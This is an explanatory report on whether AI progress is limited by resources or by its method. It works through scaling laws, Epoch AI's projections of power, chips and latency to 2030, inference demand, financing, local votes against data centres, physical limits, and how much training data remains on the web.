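# Resource Limits and Structural Limits on AI Progress

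## What is the difference between a resource limit and a structural limit?

Large language models are programs that learn, from very large bodies of text, to predict how a text continues. People use them to answer questions, write software and carry out longer tasks, and most general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) is now built on them. For years developers improved them mainly by scaling, which means building larger models and training them on more data with more computing power. Researchers disagree about how far scaling can go. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, relayed the AI100 study's finding that scaling is hitting limits. Earlier that year, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, judged that growth in computing, data and algorithms could technically continue until about 2030.

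Bengio and colleagues write that some experts expect a slowdown because data and energy may run short or because training techniques may plateau. A shortage of data or energy is a resource limit, where progress slows because an input (chips, electricity, data, money) cannot grow fast enough. A plateau in the techniques is a structural limit, where the method cannot produce some ability however much input it gets, or would need an infeasible amount.

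If a resource limit binds, progress should slow on most things at once, because most abilities draw on the same chips and data. It should pick up again when somebody buys more of the scarce input or finds a way to need less of it. The website If Anyone Builds It argues in *But won't we run out of data* that a shortage of data would slow developers only until they invented more data-efficient methods. Developers have already found ways to need less computing power. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that a better balance between model size and data was equivalent to having 1.75 to 4 times as much computing power, with no new chips. It would count against a resource claim if progress continued at its old pace after the input stopped growing, or if progress stalled while the input kept growing.

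Under a structural limit, one ability stays absent while other scores rise, and extra money only improves what the method already does well. The two kinds of limit can be hard to distinguish because data can be scarce in one field and plentiful in another, so a single flat score may reflect a shortage of data in that field.

### How developers make and run a model

A model is a neural network, a long series of simple arithmetic steps whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Most leading models use a design called the transformer, which calculates how much each part of the preceding text matters for what comes next. Models process text in units called tokens, each roughly three quarters of an English word.

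In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows, then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made that token more probable. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Bengio and colleagues say this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

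The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and the program adjusts it towards attempts that score well. In mathematics and programming, software can often check the answers, so this stage needs checkable problems more than text, and a shortage of one is a different problem from a shortage of the other. It also needs enough computing power to generate many attempts.

Using a trained model is called inference, and the model's parameters stay fixed while it runs. The model writes its answer one token at a time. A reasoning model first writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, and longer chains use more computing. Bengio and colleagues report that gains since early 2025 have come increasingly from the stages after pretraining, though larger pretraining runs still help.

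AI chips need electricity wherever they run. *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI's inputs, gives figures for Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters. Meta trained it on 16,000 H100 chips. Each needs about 1,700 watts, including cooling and supporting hardware, for a total of about 27 megawatts. An H100 can perform about 10^15 floating-point operations (FLOP, single arithmetic steps) per second at the precision Meta used. At full speed, the 16,000 chips would have performed about 10^26 FLOP over the 72 days of training. The actual run took 4 × 10^25 FLOP, so the chips delivered about 40% of their peak. AI also uses power outside training. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* estimates that training, experiments and inference each use roughly a third of AI power.

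### Two formulas

The total computing in a pretraining run follows from the size of the model and the amount of text:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) explains the 6. Processing one token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much, or 4N. Inference skips that adjustment, so it takes only about 2N per token. For Llama 3.1 405B, the formula implies about 16 trillion training tokens.

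What the computing buys is the subject of a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts a model's error. The best known comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. People call it the Chinchilla law, after the model they built to test it:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

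L is the loss, the model's average prediction error per token. For each token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a one-in-seven chance would have a loss of about 1.95. A/N^a is the error due to the model's finite size, N, and B/D^b is the error due to the finite amount of training data, D. The researchers fit the constants A, B, a and b to their results. A and B set how large each error is, while a and b set how quickly it shrinks as N and D grow. E is the loss that remains when N and D grow without end.

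*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points and found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. The corrected values are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.35 and b = 0.37. Two models trained with nearly the same compute show how the terms trade off. Gopher, the earlier model, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. With the unrounded constants, its limited size adds 0.050 to its error and its limited data adds 0.132. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so the two terms are 0.081 and 0.075. Their total is smaller than Gopher's, although Chinchilla is a quarter of the size.

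Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb, and the corrected fit supports it. Substituting D = 20N into the compute formula gives C = 120N², so a hundredfold increase in compute calls for a model ten times larger and ten times as much text. But as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, the rule minimises training loss for a fixed training budget, and developers often use far more tokens per parameter to get a small model that is cheap to run. On the figures above, Llama 3.1 405B had about 40 tokens per parameter.

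### Why E is not a ceiling on ability

No amount of size or data gets the loss below E, but this floor is a property of text, not the point where scaled-up models stop getting smarter. Hoffmann and colleagues write that E "should correspond to the entropy of natural text", meaning the unpredictability that remains even for an ideal predictor. After "she ordered a cup of", the next word may be "tea" or "coffee", and even a superhuman predictor can't know which. A value of 1.82 is equivalent, on average, to choosing among about six equally likely tokens.

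The distance to E also does not measure what a model can do. Loss is averaged over all tokens, most of which are routine, so the few that contain the decisive step of a proof barely affect it. Reinforcement learning trains models to succeed at tasks rather than to lower this loss.

E is a fitted number (Hoffmann and colleagues estimated 1.69, and the corrected fit gives 1.82), and equating it with the entropy of text is an assumption. If transformers could not learn some regularity of language at any size, the resulting loss would also be part of E, and the curve alone could not distinguish it from entropy. E could therefore include the effect of a structural limit, although it doesn't establish that one exists.

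*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) makes a related argument about whole tasks. It argues that each task has a reliability ceiling that "no model can exceed", set by how much of the uncertainty about the right output the available context can resolve. More context can close part of the gap between this ceiling and perfect reliability, but the rest comes from ambiguity in the task itself. For example, neither a human nor an AI assistant can reliably tell what a caller they have never met means by "book the usual table".

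Because loss is a poor guide to ability, forecasters often use the time horizon instead. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) define the 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take for tasks that a model completes half the time. Their organisation, METR, times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs the model on the same set, fits an S-shaped curve of the model's success rate against human time, and finds the time at which the curve crosses 50%. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR cautions that the horizon measures task difficulty, not how long a system can work alone. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current set.

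A general shortage of inputs should slow the growth of the time horizon. A structural limit might not affect it at all if the tasks do not require the missing ability. Even when some tasks do require it, an average across tasks can hide the limit. METR found that GPT-5, with a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of tasks of around that length, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. The tasks it always failed are the place to look for a structural limit, although the average cannot show whether one caused those failures.

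### Three strengths of structural claim

People who say that AI "cannot" do something may mean very different things. The most sweeping claim is that no computer could do it. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) draw on limits of computation, information and learning to argue that scaling helps with some failures but cannot help with others. An experiment can't overturn a valid theorem, but it can overturn the claim that the theorem rules out a practical ability. If a machine does the practical job well, the job never required the impossible computation. A person doing it well is also evidence of this for anyone who thinks a computer could in principle simulate a brain.

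A narrower claim is that computers could have a given ability, but not with a particular architecture or training method. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, reports that some researchers think the structure of language models can never represent the world as humans do, while others blame the way developers train them. It quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist: "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs." This narrower claim would be wrong if a model of the same design, trained in the same way, showed the ability on fresh problems.

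Such refutations do happen, and they tend to start arguments about what "the same way" means. Bengio and colleagues recall that models improved sharply at adding large numbers once users prompted them to work step by step. The obstacle had been the way people ran the models, which made them answer in one go. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (2026) describes a case where greater size alone improved performance. It tested models on "impossible" languages, which are artificial languages that break the structures linguists regard as essential to human language. Small models relied on syntax and struggled, while models with billions of parameters relied more on meaning and did much better. A failure in a small model is weak evidence of a structural limit unless it persists as the model grows.

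The mildest claim is that the method can reach the goal, but each equal step forward multiplies the resources needed. Kaplan and colleagues found that doubling the parameters, with ample data, cut the loss by only about 5%. Each further 5% cut takes another doubling. Evidence against the claim would be later steps that need far fewer resources than this pattern predicts.

*LLM Capability Limits* (2026) distinguishes a temporary shortage of resources from what a family of models cannot achieve even as its resources grow without bound. By that test, an exponentially growing cost is a resource shortage. But for anyone with a finite budget it behaves like a structural limit, because doubling the spending buys only one more step of progress and does not restore the earlier pace.

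### The child and the model

Children receive 10 million to 100 million words in early development, according to *Baby Scale* (2026), while large models often train on 1 trillion to 10 trillion. One can read this gap as evidence of a shortage of data or of the wrong learning method.

If the limit is a shortage of data, a child's ability to learn from far less than a model uses is encouraging. *If Anyone Builds It* treats human efficiency as proof that such learning is possible, and so that a remedy can be found. Scale also helps a little, since Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models need fewer examples than small ones to reach a given performance. But the child may have more data, of another kind. The Vietnamese news site Kiến Thức, in *“Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh*, reports LeCun's calculation that a four-year-old has taken in nearly 100 terabytes through the eyes, against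 some 60 terabytes of text for a typical large model. Raw bytes are a crude measure, since one moment's view mostly repeats the last, and LeCun himself concludes that more text will not be enough.

On the other reading, the shape of the learning curve matters more than the totals. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026) finds that children learn more from each additional unit of language than from the one before, while language models do not, even when trained on speech addressed to children. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) notes that if intelligence means efficiency in acquiring skills, as the AI researcher François Chollet defines it, the gap is a difference "in kind rather than degree". However, it treats the word counts as comparable only to an order of magnitude.

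Researchers can test the two readings by holding the data at a child's level and changing something else. The BabyLM Challenge, a competition for models trained on child-sized amounts of text, does roughly this, and *Once Upon a Time* (2025) reports that the challenge's most promising gains came from changes in architecture and training objective. This suggests that the method is at fault, but also that ordinary engineering can reduce the fault. If a larger model of the present kind began to learn faster over time, as children do, on the same input, that would be strong evidence against the structural reading. If this speed-up required a new learning rule, the critics would have been right about the present method, but the shortage of data would still ease.

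## How far can chips, electricity and signal delays let training grow?

In 2024 Epoch AI studied whether training runs could keep growing until 2030. The study is a useful example of a resource argument because it converts every input into the same unit, the largest training run that the input would allow. Training compute had been growing about fourfold a year, and the largest runs had reached about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Six more years of growth at that rate would bring them to about 2 × 10^29 FLOP. That is 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. GPT-4 took 10,000 times as much as GPT-2, a 2019 model that could produce only rudimentary text.

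The researchers estimated a range for how much of each input a single developer could obtain by 2030, and gave each range an 80% chance of containing the true value. They counted chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match a mixed stock of chips in total speed.

| Constraint | What one developer could have by 2030 | Largest run it allows (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts (GW) | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
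| Power across many US sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Signal delays | no supply to buy; a limit on speed | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

They concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible, limited first by power and then by chips. Their estimate for training data had the widest range. By "feasible" they meant that the necessary resources would be available, and they left open whether anyone would pay for them.

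### A run that needs 6 gigawatts

A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is about 5,000 times the size of the one that produced Llama 3.1 405B, which needed 27 megawatts. With nothing else changed, it would need 135 GW. The study then allows for three savings. Chips had been gaining about 1.28 times a year in operations per unit of energy, which comes to a factor of 4 by 2030. Calculating with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers saves another factor of 2. Training runs had also been getting about 20% longer each year, and a run three times as long needs a third of the power at any moment. Together:

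$$\frac{5{,}000}{4 \times 2 \times 3} \times 27\ \text{MW} \approx 5.6\ \text{GW}$$

Epoch rounds this to 6 GW. That is a small share of total US power station capacity, which is about 1,200 GW, but it is difficult to supply to a single site. Even aluminium smelters, among the most power-intensive industrial sites, need only about 1 GW.

The longer run looks like the least secure of the three savings. Tripling Llama's 72 days gives about seven months, and a developer that trains for that long risks losing to a rival who starts later with better chips and methods. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that longer runs had supplied about a third of all scaling since 2018, and that growth could slow after 2027 if runs stopped getting longer. If the run stays at 72 days, the calculation above gives 17 GW. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a later report commissioned by Google DeepMind, directly extrapolates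 the power use of the largest runs, which grows 2.1 times a year, and estimates about 10 GW for a run of only 10^29 FLOP. That is more than three times as much power per unit of computing as in the 2024 study.

A developer could collect this much power at one campus or spread the run over many. For the second option, Epoch AI started from about 40 GW of US data-centre capacity in 2024 and assumed it would grow 15% a year to 90 GW. Other uses would take 60 GW of that. If the leading developer held a third of the remaining 30 GW and put 80% of its share into one run, the run would have about 8 GW.

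Time limits the growth of the power supply more than money does. An H100 cost about $30,000, and powering it with a new gas plant with carbon capture would have added about 20%, including fuel. By 2030 it would add closer to 40%, because the price of computing was falling faster than its energy use. Gas and solar plants can be built in under two years, but transmission lines typically take about ten, and new US power plants were waiting an average of five years to connect to the grid. The study therefore assumed that supply would grow no faster than utilities and independent analysts were forecasting.

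### Chips and the memory beside them

A training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents. The study's median projection was that 100 million could be available for it, but the range is wide because two manufacturing steps were hard to speed up.

Advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory were scarcer in 2024 than the capacity to make the processors themselves. The 2 million H100s that Nvidia was expected to ship that year would have used about 5% of the capacity of one type of production line at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes them. TSMC then has to join each processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which is the packaging step. It was more than doubling its packaging capacity during 2024 and planned to expand it by 60% a year after that. The memory was nearly sold out until 2026. Its makers expected to double or triple output in 2024, but largely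 by converting production lines for ordinary memory, which shifts the shortage to buyers of other computers and can continue only while there are lines left to convert.

From these figures, the researchers assumed that production of AI processors would grow 30% to 100% a year and that each year's chips would be 44% faster than the previous year's. Together, these rates would multiply computing power by 1.9 to 2.9 each year.

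### Why more chips eventually stop helping

Even with unlimited chips and power, training would take a minimum amount of time because some of its steps must happen one after another.

A transformer consists of layers, and each layer needs the output of the one before. Training runs forward through the layers to make predictions, then backward to work out how to adjust the parameters. Spreading a layer over more chips speeds up its arithmetic, but the chips still need time to start each calculation and exchange results. On the hardware that Epoch AI examined, this took at least 13.7 microseconds for each large matrix multiplication. A layer has four of these in sequence, and training passes through each layer twice, so each layer takes at least about 110 microseconds, however many chips share the work.

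Training also proceeds in batches. The program processes a batch of tokens together, adjusts the parameters once, and starts the next batch with the adjusted parameters. Batches therefore have to follow one another, and the shortest possible training time is

$$T_{\min} = t \times L \times \frac{D}{B}$$

where t is the delay per layer, L is the number of layers, D is the number of training tokens and B is the number of tokens in a batch. D/B is the number of batches.

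The obvious remedy is to use larger batches, so that fewer are needed to cover the same text. A larger batch gives a more accurate estimate of how to adjust the parameters. Beyond the critical batch size, however, extra tokens barely improve the adjustment, and the developer pays for more computing without making the run much shorter.

This limit is far away in one of the study's cases, which assumes a batch of 60 million tokens (the rumoured figure for GPT-4), a delay of 120 microseconds per layer and a nine-month run. The largest model that fits has 700 trillion parameters. At 20 tokens per parameter, it needs 14 quadrillion tokens, or about 230 million batches. That leaves a tenth of a second for each batch, enough for roughly 800 layers. The run would take 6 × 10^31 FLOP, 300 times the 2030 target. The case is optimistic in counting only delays within a single server. Connecting many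 servers raises the delay to about 400 microseconds per layer and lowers the ceiling to 7 × 10^30 FLOP. The ceiling would be higher if batches grew with the model, if the model had fewer layers, or if servers were connected more directly.

Spreading training across distant data centres adds little delay. Light in a fibre-optic cable takes about 55 milliseconds to travel an 11,000-kilometre loop around the main US data centres, and the sites need two such trips to combine their adjustments after each batch. A 300-day run could still fit in about 240 million batches. The volume of data is a greater difficulty, because each set of adjustments contains trillions of numbers. But developers can lay more fibre, and the study estimated that the connections likely by 2030 would support training runs of at least 3 × 10^29 FLOP. Google reportedly trained its Gemini Ultra model across several data centres.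 Epoch AI adds that when a model generates its own training material, as in reinforcement learning, much of that work can run at separate sites.

### The forecast against 2025 and 2026

The largest run on the study's path would have used about 2 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025 and 8 × 10^26 in 2026. Epoch AI's July 2026 summary listed the largest known run as Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5 × 10^26. The industry was ahead of the path in 2025, but no known run had reached the 2026 level by July. Developers seldom publish their training compute, so a larger unannounced run is quite possible.

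From 5 × 10^26 in 2025, reaching 2 × 10^29 in 2030 means growing 400-fold in five years:

$$400^{1/5} \approx 3.3$$

Training compute would have to grow by a factor of 3.3 a year, which is slower than the roughly fivefold yearly growth that Epoch measures for frontier language models since 2020. If Grok 4 still held the record at the end of 2026, compute would have to grow by a factor of about 4.5 a year over the remaining four years.

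The machines for such runs have been growing about as fast as needed. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3 times a year. xAI's Colossus 1 held the record in September 2024 with 100,000 H100-equivalents, and Meta's Prometheus held it in May 2026 with 760,000. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found a doubling time of nine months for the leading machines between 2019 and 2025. The sites planned as of June 2026 suggest that growth will slow, with the record rising from 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026 to 3.7 million at the start of 2028. That is a doubling every ten months, although an unannounced site could change this.

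Power at the largest site has been doubling every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch's ranking of September 2026 put the largest operating site, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, at just under 1 GW. That site had nearly reached the bottom of the 2030 range for a campus four years early, and another 27 months at the same pace would bring one site to 6 GW. Computing per site grew 3.3 times a year and power 2.3 times, which implies that computing per watt grew about 1.4 times a year. This estimate is rough because it compares two separate trends, but it is higher than the 1.28 that the 2024 study assumed.

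Chip supply has grown within the range the study expected. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a gap between chip generations. Nvidia is no longer the only large source. Broadcom's shipments of the TPU, Google's own AI chip, doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. For comparison, 20.2 million AI chips were sold worldwide through 2025, according to *Largest AI Data Center*.

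A single run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would have occupied nearly that entire stock. If the stock grew 2.5-fold a year, it would reach close to 2 billion H100-equivalents by the end of 2030, and the run would need only about 1% of it. Powering all those chips is the harder problem. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (January 2026) reported that the world's AI chips needed over 10 GW. If total AI power grew 1.5- to 2-fold a year, as Epoch projects, 10 GW would become roughly 75 to 320 GW by the end of 2030. Power may therefore constrain the industry as a whole well before it prevents any one developer from attempting a single very large run.

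China has a different bottleneck, a shortage of good chips, and more electricity would do little for developers who lack them. Chinese power companies installed over a terawatt of generating capacity in a decade, yet in November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, which uses the company's own chips, had only 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

### The competition from users

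Developers also need chips to run the models they have trained. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026) estimates how many tokens the world's newest Nvidia chips could generate if they all ran Kimi K2.6, an open trillion-parameter model.

The calculation depends as much on memory as on arithmetic. The parameters take up 500 gigabytes, and the system has to read them again for each new token. A rack of 72 chips can read them in about 0.9 milliseconds, and each reading can serve hundreds of users at once. But the rack also has to read a stored record of each user's preceding text, and that record grows with the text. After checking the calculation against 111 real test runs, the authors estimated a capacity of 20 billion tokens a second for requests of 8,000 tokens. Capacity drops to 500 million tokens a second for requests of 128,000 tokens, which are typical of long programming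 sessions.

They found this capacity to be growing by a factor of 3.4 a year. Demand is harder to measure. Google's token count and an estimate for all providers had both grown about tenfold in a year. If everyone who programs with AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple, programmers alone would want 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second. That could already exceed what the chips can supply on the longest requests.

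However, tenfold growth in tokens does not mean tenfold growth in the need for chips, because the counts combine tokens from large models with tokens from small ones, which take less computing, and the small models keep getting better. Supply has also improved faster than the May estimate assumed. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that capacity for agentic work, in which a model carries out long tasks with software tools, had grown 4.6 times in a year, although the underlying computing capacity had grown only 2.6 times. The shortage did lead Anthropic to reduce its users' quotas at peak hours, but nobody outside the companies can say with much confidence how large it is.

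Epoch AI argues that a shortage of this kind should take chips away from training only to a limited extent, because a better-trained model needs less computing to give an equally good answer. In its example, a developer uses 100 units of computing to run models and 1 to train them. Using ten units for each would give the same quality of output with about a fifth of the total, so cutting training to serve more users would be wasteful. The argument depends on extra training continuing to reduce the computing needed to run models at that rate, and a company with impatient customers may not wait for the better model.

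For a while, leading developers can also increase their computing faster than the world supply grows, by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used under half. They could perhaps keep growing by more than 2.5 times a year for a few more years, after which the growth of the supply would limit them.

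### Who pays

*AI in 2030* estimates that the hardware for the largest training run of 2030 would cost about $200 billion, close to 1% of US economic output. The developer would use the same machines for other work afterwards, so the model's share of that cost would be billions of dollars.

Epoch AI reports that US investment in data centres, computing hardware and networks reached 1.4% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, double its earlier share. In June it projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. A company in that position has to draw on savings, borrow or find outside investors, so it depends more on what lenders and investors think of AI.

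Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its computing bill has been growing fourfold a year, and OpenAI's threefold. In an August case study of Anthropic's expansion, Epoch judged financing unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

That judgement covers the near term. Epoch AI treats investment as a key uncertainty, since investors can commit money years before the returns arrive and can withdraw it for reasons unrelated to the technology. At the time of the report, AI developers' revenues were growing two to three times a year, and on that trend they would reach hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, enough to support the projected spending. If customers stopped finding each new model worth more than the last, revenue would fall short, and a lack of money would limit training even if chips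 and electricity were available. The underlying cause could well be a structural limit on what the models can do.

### Votes against data centres

Local opposition was a minor item in the 2024 study, which mentioned political constraints on power plants and transmission lines and called them possibly malleable. By late 2026 it had become much more prominent. On 3 November, voters in ten US states decided 41 local measures on data centres, and National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counts 40 results in favour of new limits or requirements. (Other counts differ slightly, depending on which measures they include.) Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a major or crucial factor in their vote for Congress. Texas may impose broader limits. Its governor-elect, Gina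 Hinojosa, has called for an immediate moratorium, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026).

The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) found at least six outright bans among the successful ballot measures on data centers. Many of the others set conditions, such as a public vote on large projects, a 180-day pause or a cap on power, typically 25 megawatts. State law often protects projects that already have approval. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) overstates what most of the measures do by describing them as bans on construction or halts to all planned facilities.

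A 25-megawatt cap is still severe for large training runs. It is slightly less than Meta needed for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, and a 6 GW run would take 240 such sites. But each cap applies only in the town that passes it. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections*, more than 300 local bans across the country had delayed just three projects, totaling 2.3 GW, while the industry expected to bring 38 GW online by 2027. Developers can also build abroad. OpenAI's planned site in the United Arab Emirates would have 2 million H100-equivalents by 2028 on Epoch AI's projections. The votes are more likely to affect sites that would open near the end of the decade, which a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need and which don't yet have approval. State or national restrictions would have a far larger effect than town ordinances.

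### The physical ceiling

Physics sets a limit of its own, and Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which its authors call a rough research note, estimates how far away it is. Their starting point is Landauer's bound, the smallest amount of energy that a computer must spend to erase one bit of information:

$$E_{\min} = k_B T \ln 2$$

Here k_B is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and T is the temperature of the computer in kelvins. At room temperature, one joule is enough for at most about 3 × 10^20 erasures. An operation on two 8-bit numbers produces a single 8-bit number, so it loses 8 bits. Rounding this up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps gives a ceiling of 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. Present chips perform about 10^13, which leaves room for a 3-million-fold improvement, or about 6.5 orders of magnitude.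 A computer that never erased information could in principle exceed this ceiling.

Engineers may not get anywhere near Landauer's bound. Forethought cites an Epoch estimate that present chip technology could become about 200 times more energy-efficient. If efficiency improves 1.28-fold a year, reaching that level would take over 20 years, and reaching Landauer's bound would take about 60.

Energy supply also has a distant ceiling. AI chips used perhaps 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity when Forethought wrote, and its authors suppose that this share could rise a hundredfold. They estimate that solar power on Earth could multiply the energy people capture by another 3,000, bringing the total room for growth to about five orders of magnitude. They also make a much looser guess that software could improve by about 12 more orders of magnitude, based on how little computing a human brain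 needs to learn.

Money would run out much sooner. The hardware cost of the largest AI clusters has been growing 1.9 times a year. If that rate continued from $200 billion in 2030, the hardware for the largest cluster in 2038 would cost about $34 trillion, more than the United States now produces in a year.

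## Will AI developers run out of training data?

Data had the widest range of estimates among the four constraints in Epoch AI's 2024 study. Epoch AI estimated that developers could have the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens by 2030, enough for training runs of 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP. The bottom of that range is below the 2 × 10^29 FLOP that power and chips would probably allow, and the top is a thousand times that amount. The range is wide because of uncertainty about the size of the web, how much of its text is worth using, how many times a model can usefully train on it, and how much images and video can add.

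### Counting the web

In *Will we run out of ML data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) expected developers to exhaust high-quality text around 2024 and low-quality text between 2030 and 2050. But the Epoch AI staff they polled thought there was only about a 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040.

The same six researchers later revised the date in *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024). They gave an 80% chance that developers would be using the whole stock of public human text sometime between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the median.

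Villalobos and colleagues start their estimate from Google's index, which they put at about 250 billion pages. An average page has around 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes, which gives about 440 trillion tokens in total. After allowing for the uncertainty in each number, they arrive at 510 trillion, with a 95% range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

The team then adjusted the stock for quality and repeated use. Much web text is junk, and filtering experiments suggested that developers could train on 10% to 40% of all web text without making the model noticeably worse. Developers can also train on the same text several times, which the team counted as multiplying the stock by three to five. Keeping a fifth of 510 trillion tokens and counting it four times gives about 400 trillion. The team's main estimate is 300 trillion "effective" tokens, with a range of 100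 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

The largest known datasets in 2024 had 10 to 15 trillion tokens. Datasets had been growing by a factor of 2.4 a year, while the web was growing by at most 10% a year. If datasets kept growing at the same rate for four more years, the largest would have between 330 and 500 trillion tokens, roughly the whole stock of text on the web.

The forecast moved because researchers had learned to use more of the web. In 2022 the team counted about 10 trillion tokens as high-quality, assuming that half of good training data had to come from curated sources such as books and scientific papers. Later experiments found that carefully filtered web pages could outperform curated collections, which raised the estimate fivefold. Evidence on training repeatedly on the same data raised it by another factor of two to five. Developers could still use up the stock sooner if they train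 smaller models on more text to make them cheaper to run. Depending on how far they take this, the stock could run out by 2027 or even 2025.

### A run that needs 820 trillion tokens

With 20 tokens per parameter, C = 120N². For the run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP that Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030:

$$N = \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 10^{29}}{120}} \approx 4.1 \times 10^{13}, \qquad D = 20N \approx 8.2 \times 10^{14}$$

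At 20 tokens per parameter, the run needs about 41 trillion parameters and 820 trillion tokens, which is 2.7 times the central estimate of the effective stock. At 100 tokens per parameter, it would need 1.8 quadrillion tokens. Grok 4 used 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Even if xAI had spent all of that on pretraining, the 20-to-1 ratio would require only about 41 trillion tokens, so the largest known run as of mid-2026 was still well within the estimated stock.

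A developer with too little text can also build a larger model than the 20-to-1 rule recommends. In the Chinchilla formula, enlarging the model reduces the error from limited size but not the error from limited data. With the corrected constants, a model about three and a half times larger, trained on 300 trillion tokens, would match the loss of the 820-trillion-token run using roughly a third more computation. It would also cost about three and a half times as much to run.

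Using a larger model to make up for limited data fails if the stock is only 100 trillion tokens, the bottom of its estimated range. The error from limited data alone would then be nearly as large as the total error the target allows, and no affordable model could reach the target. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that oversized models could deliver gains equivalent to at most a hundredfold increase in compute before progress levels off. All of these figures are extrapolated from a formula fitted to models thousands of times smaller.

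### Reading the same text again

Most early language models read their training text once. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to find out what further passes are worth. In one comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters read 44 billion tokens four times, and another of the same size read 178 billion different tokens once. The first ended with only 0.5% more loss. They summed up their results in a formula for the amount of fresh text that would do the same job:

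$$D' = U + U R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)$$

Here U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a fitted constant of about 15. Four passes are worth 3.7 times the original text, and sixteen passes are worth about 10.5 times. The total never exceeds 16 times the original text, however many passes the model makes.

Newer measurements are less generous. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared each repeated run directly with runs on fresh text. A second pass was nearly as good as new data, but the value of later passes fell quickly. They estimate the number of passes at which repeated tokens are worth, on average, half as much as fresh ones:

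$$R_c \approx 2.7 \left(\frac{D}{N}\right)^{0.24}$$

At 20 tokens per parameter, this comes to about 5.5 passes. They also found that too many passes can produce a worse model than a single pass over the same text. This happened in about a quarter of the repeated runs for which they could make the comparison.

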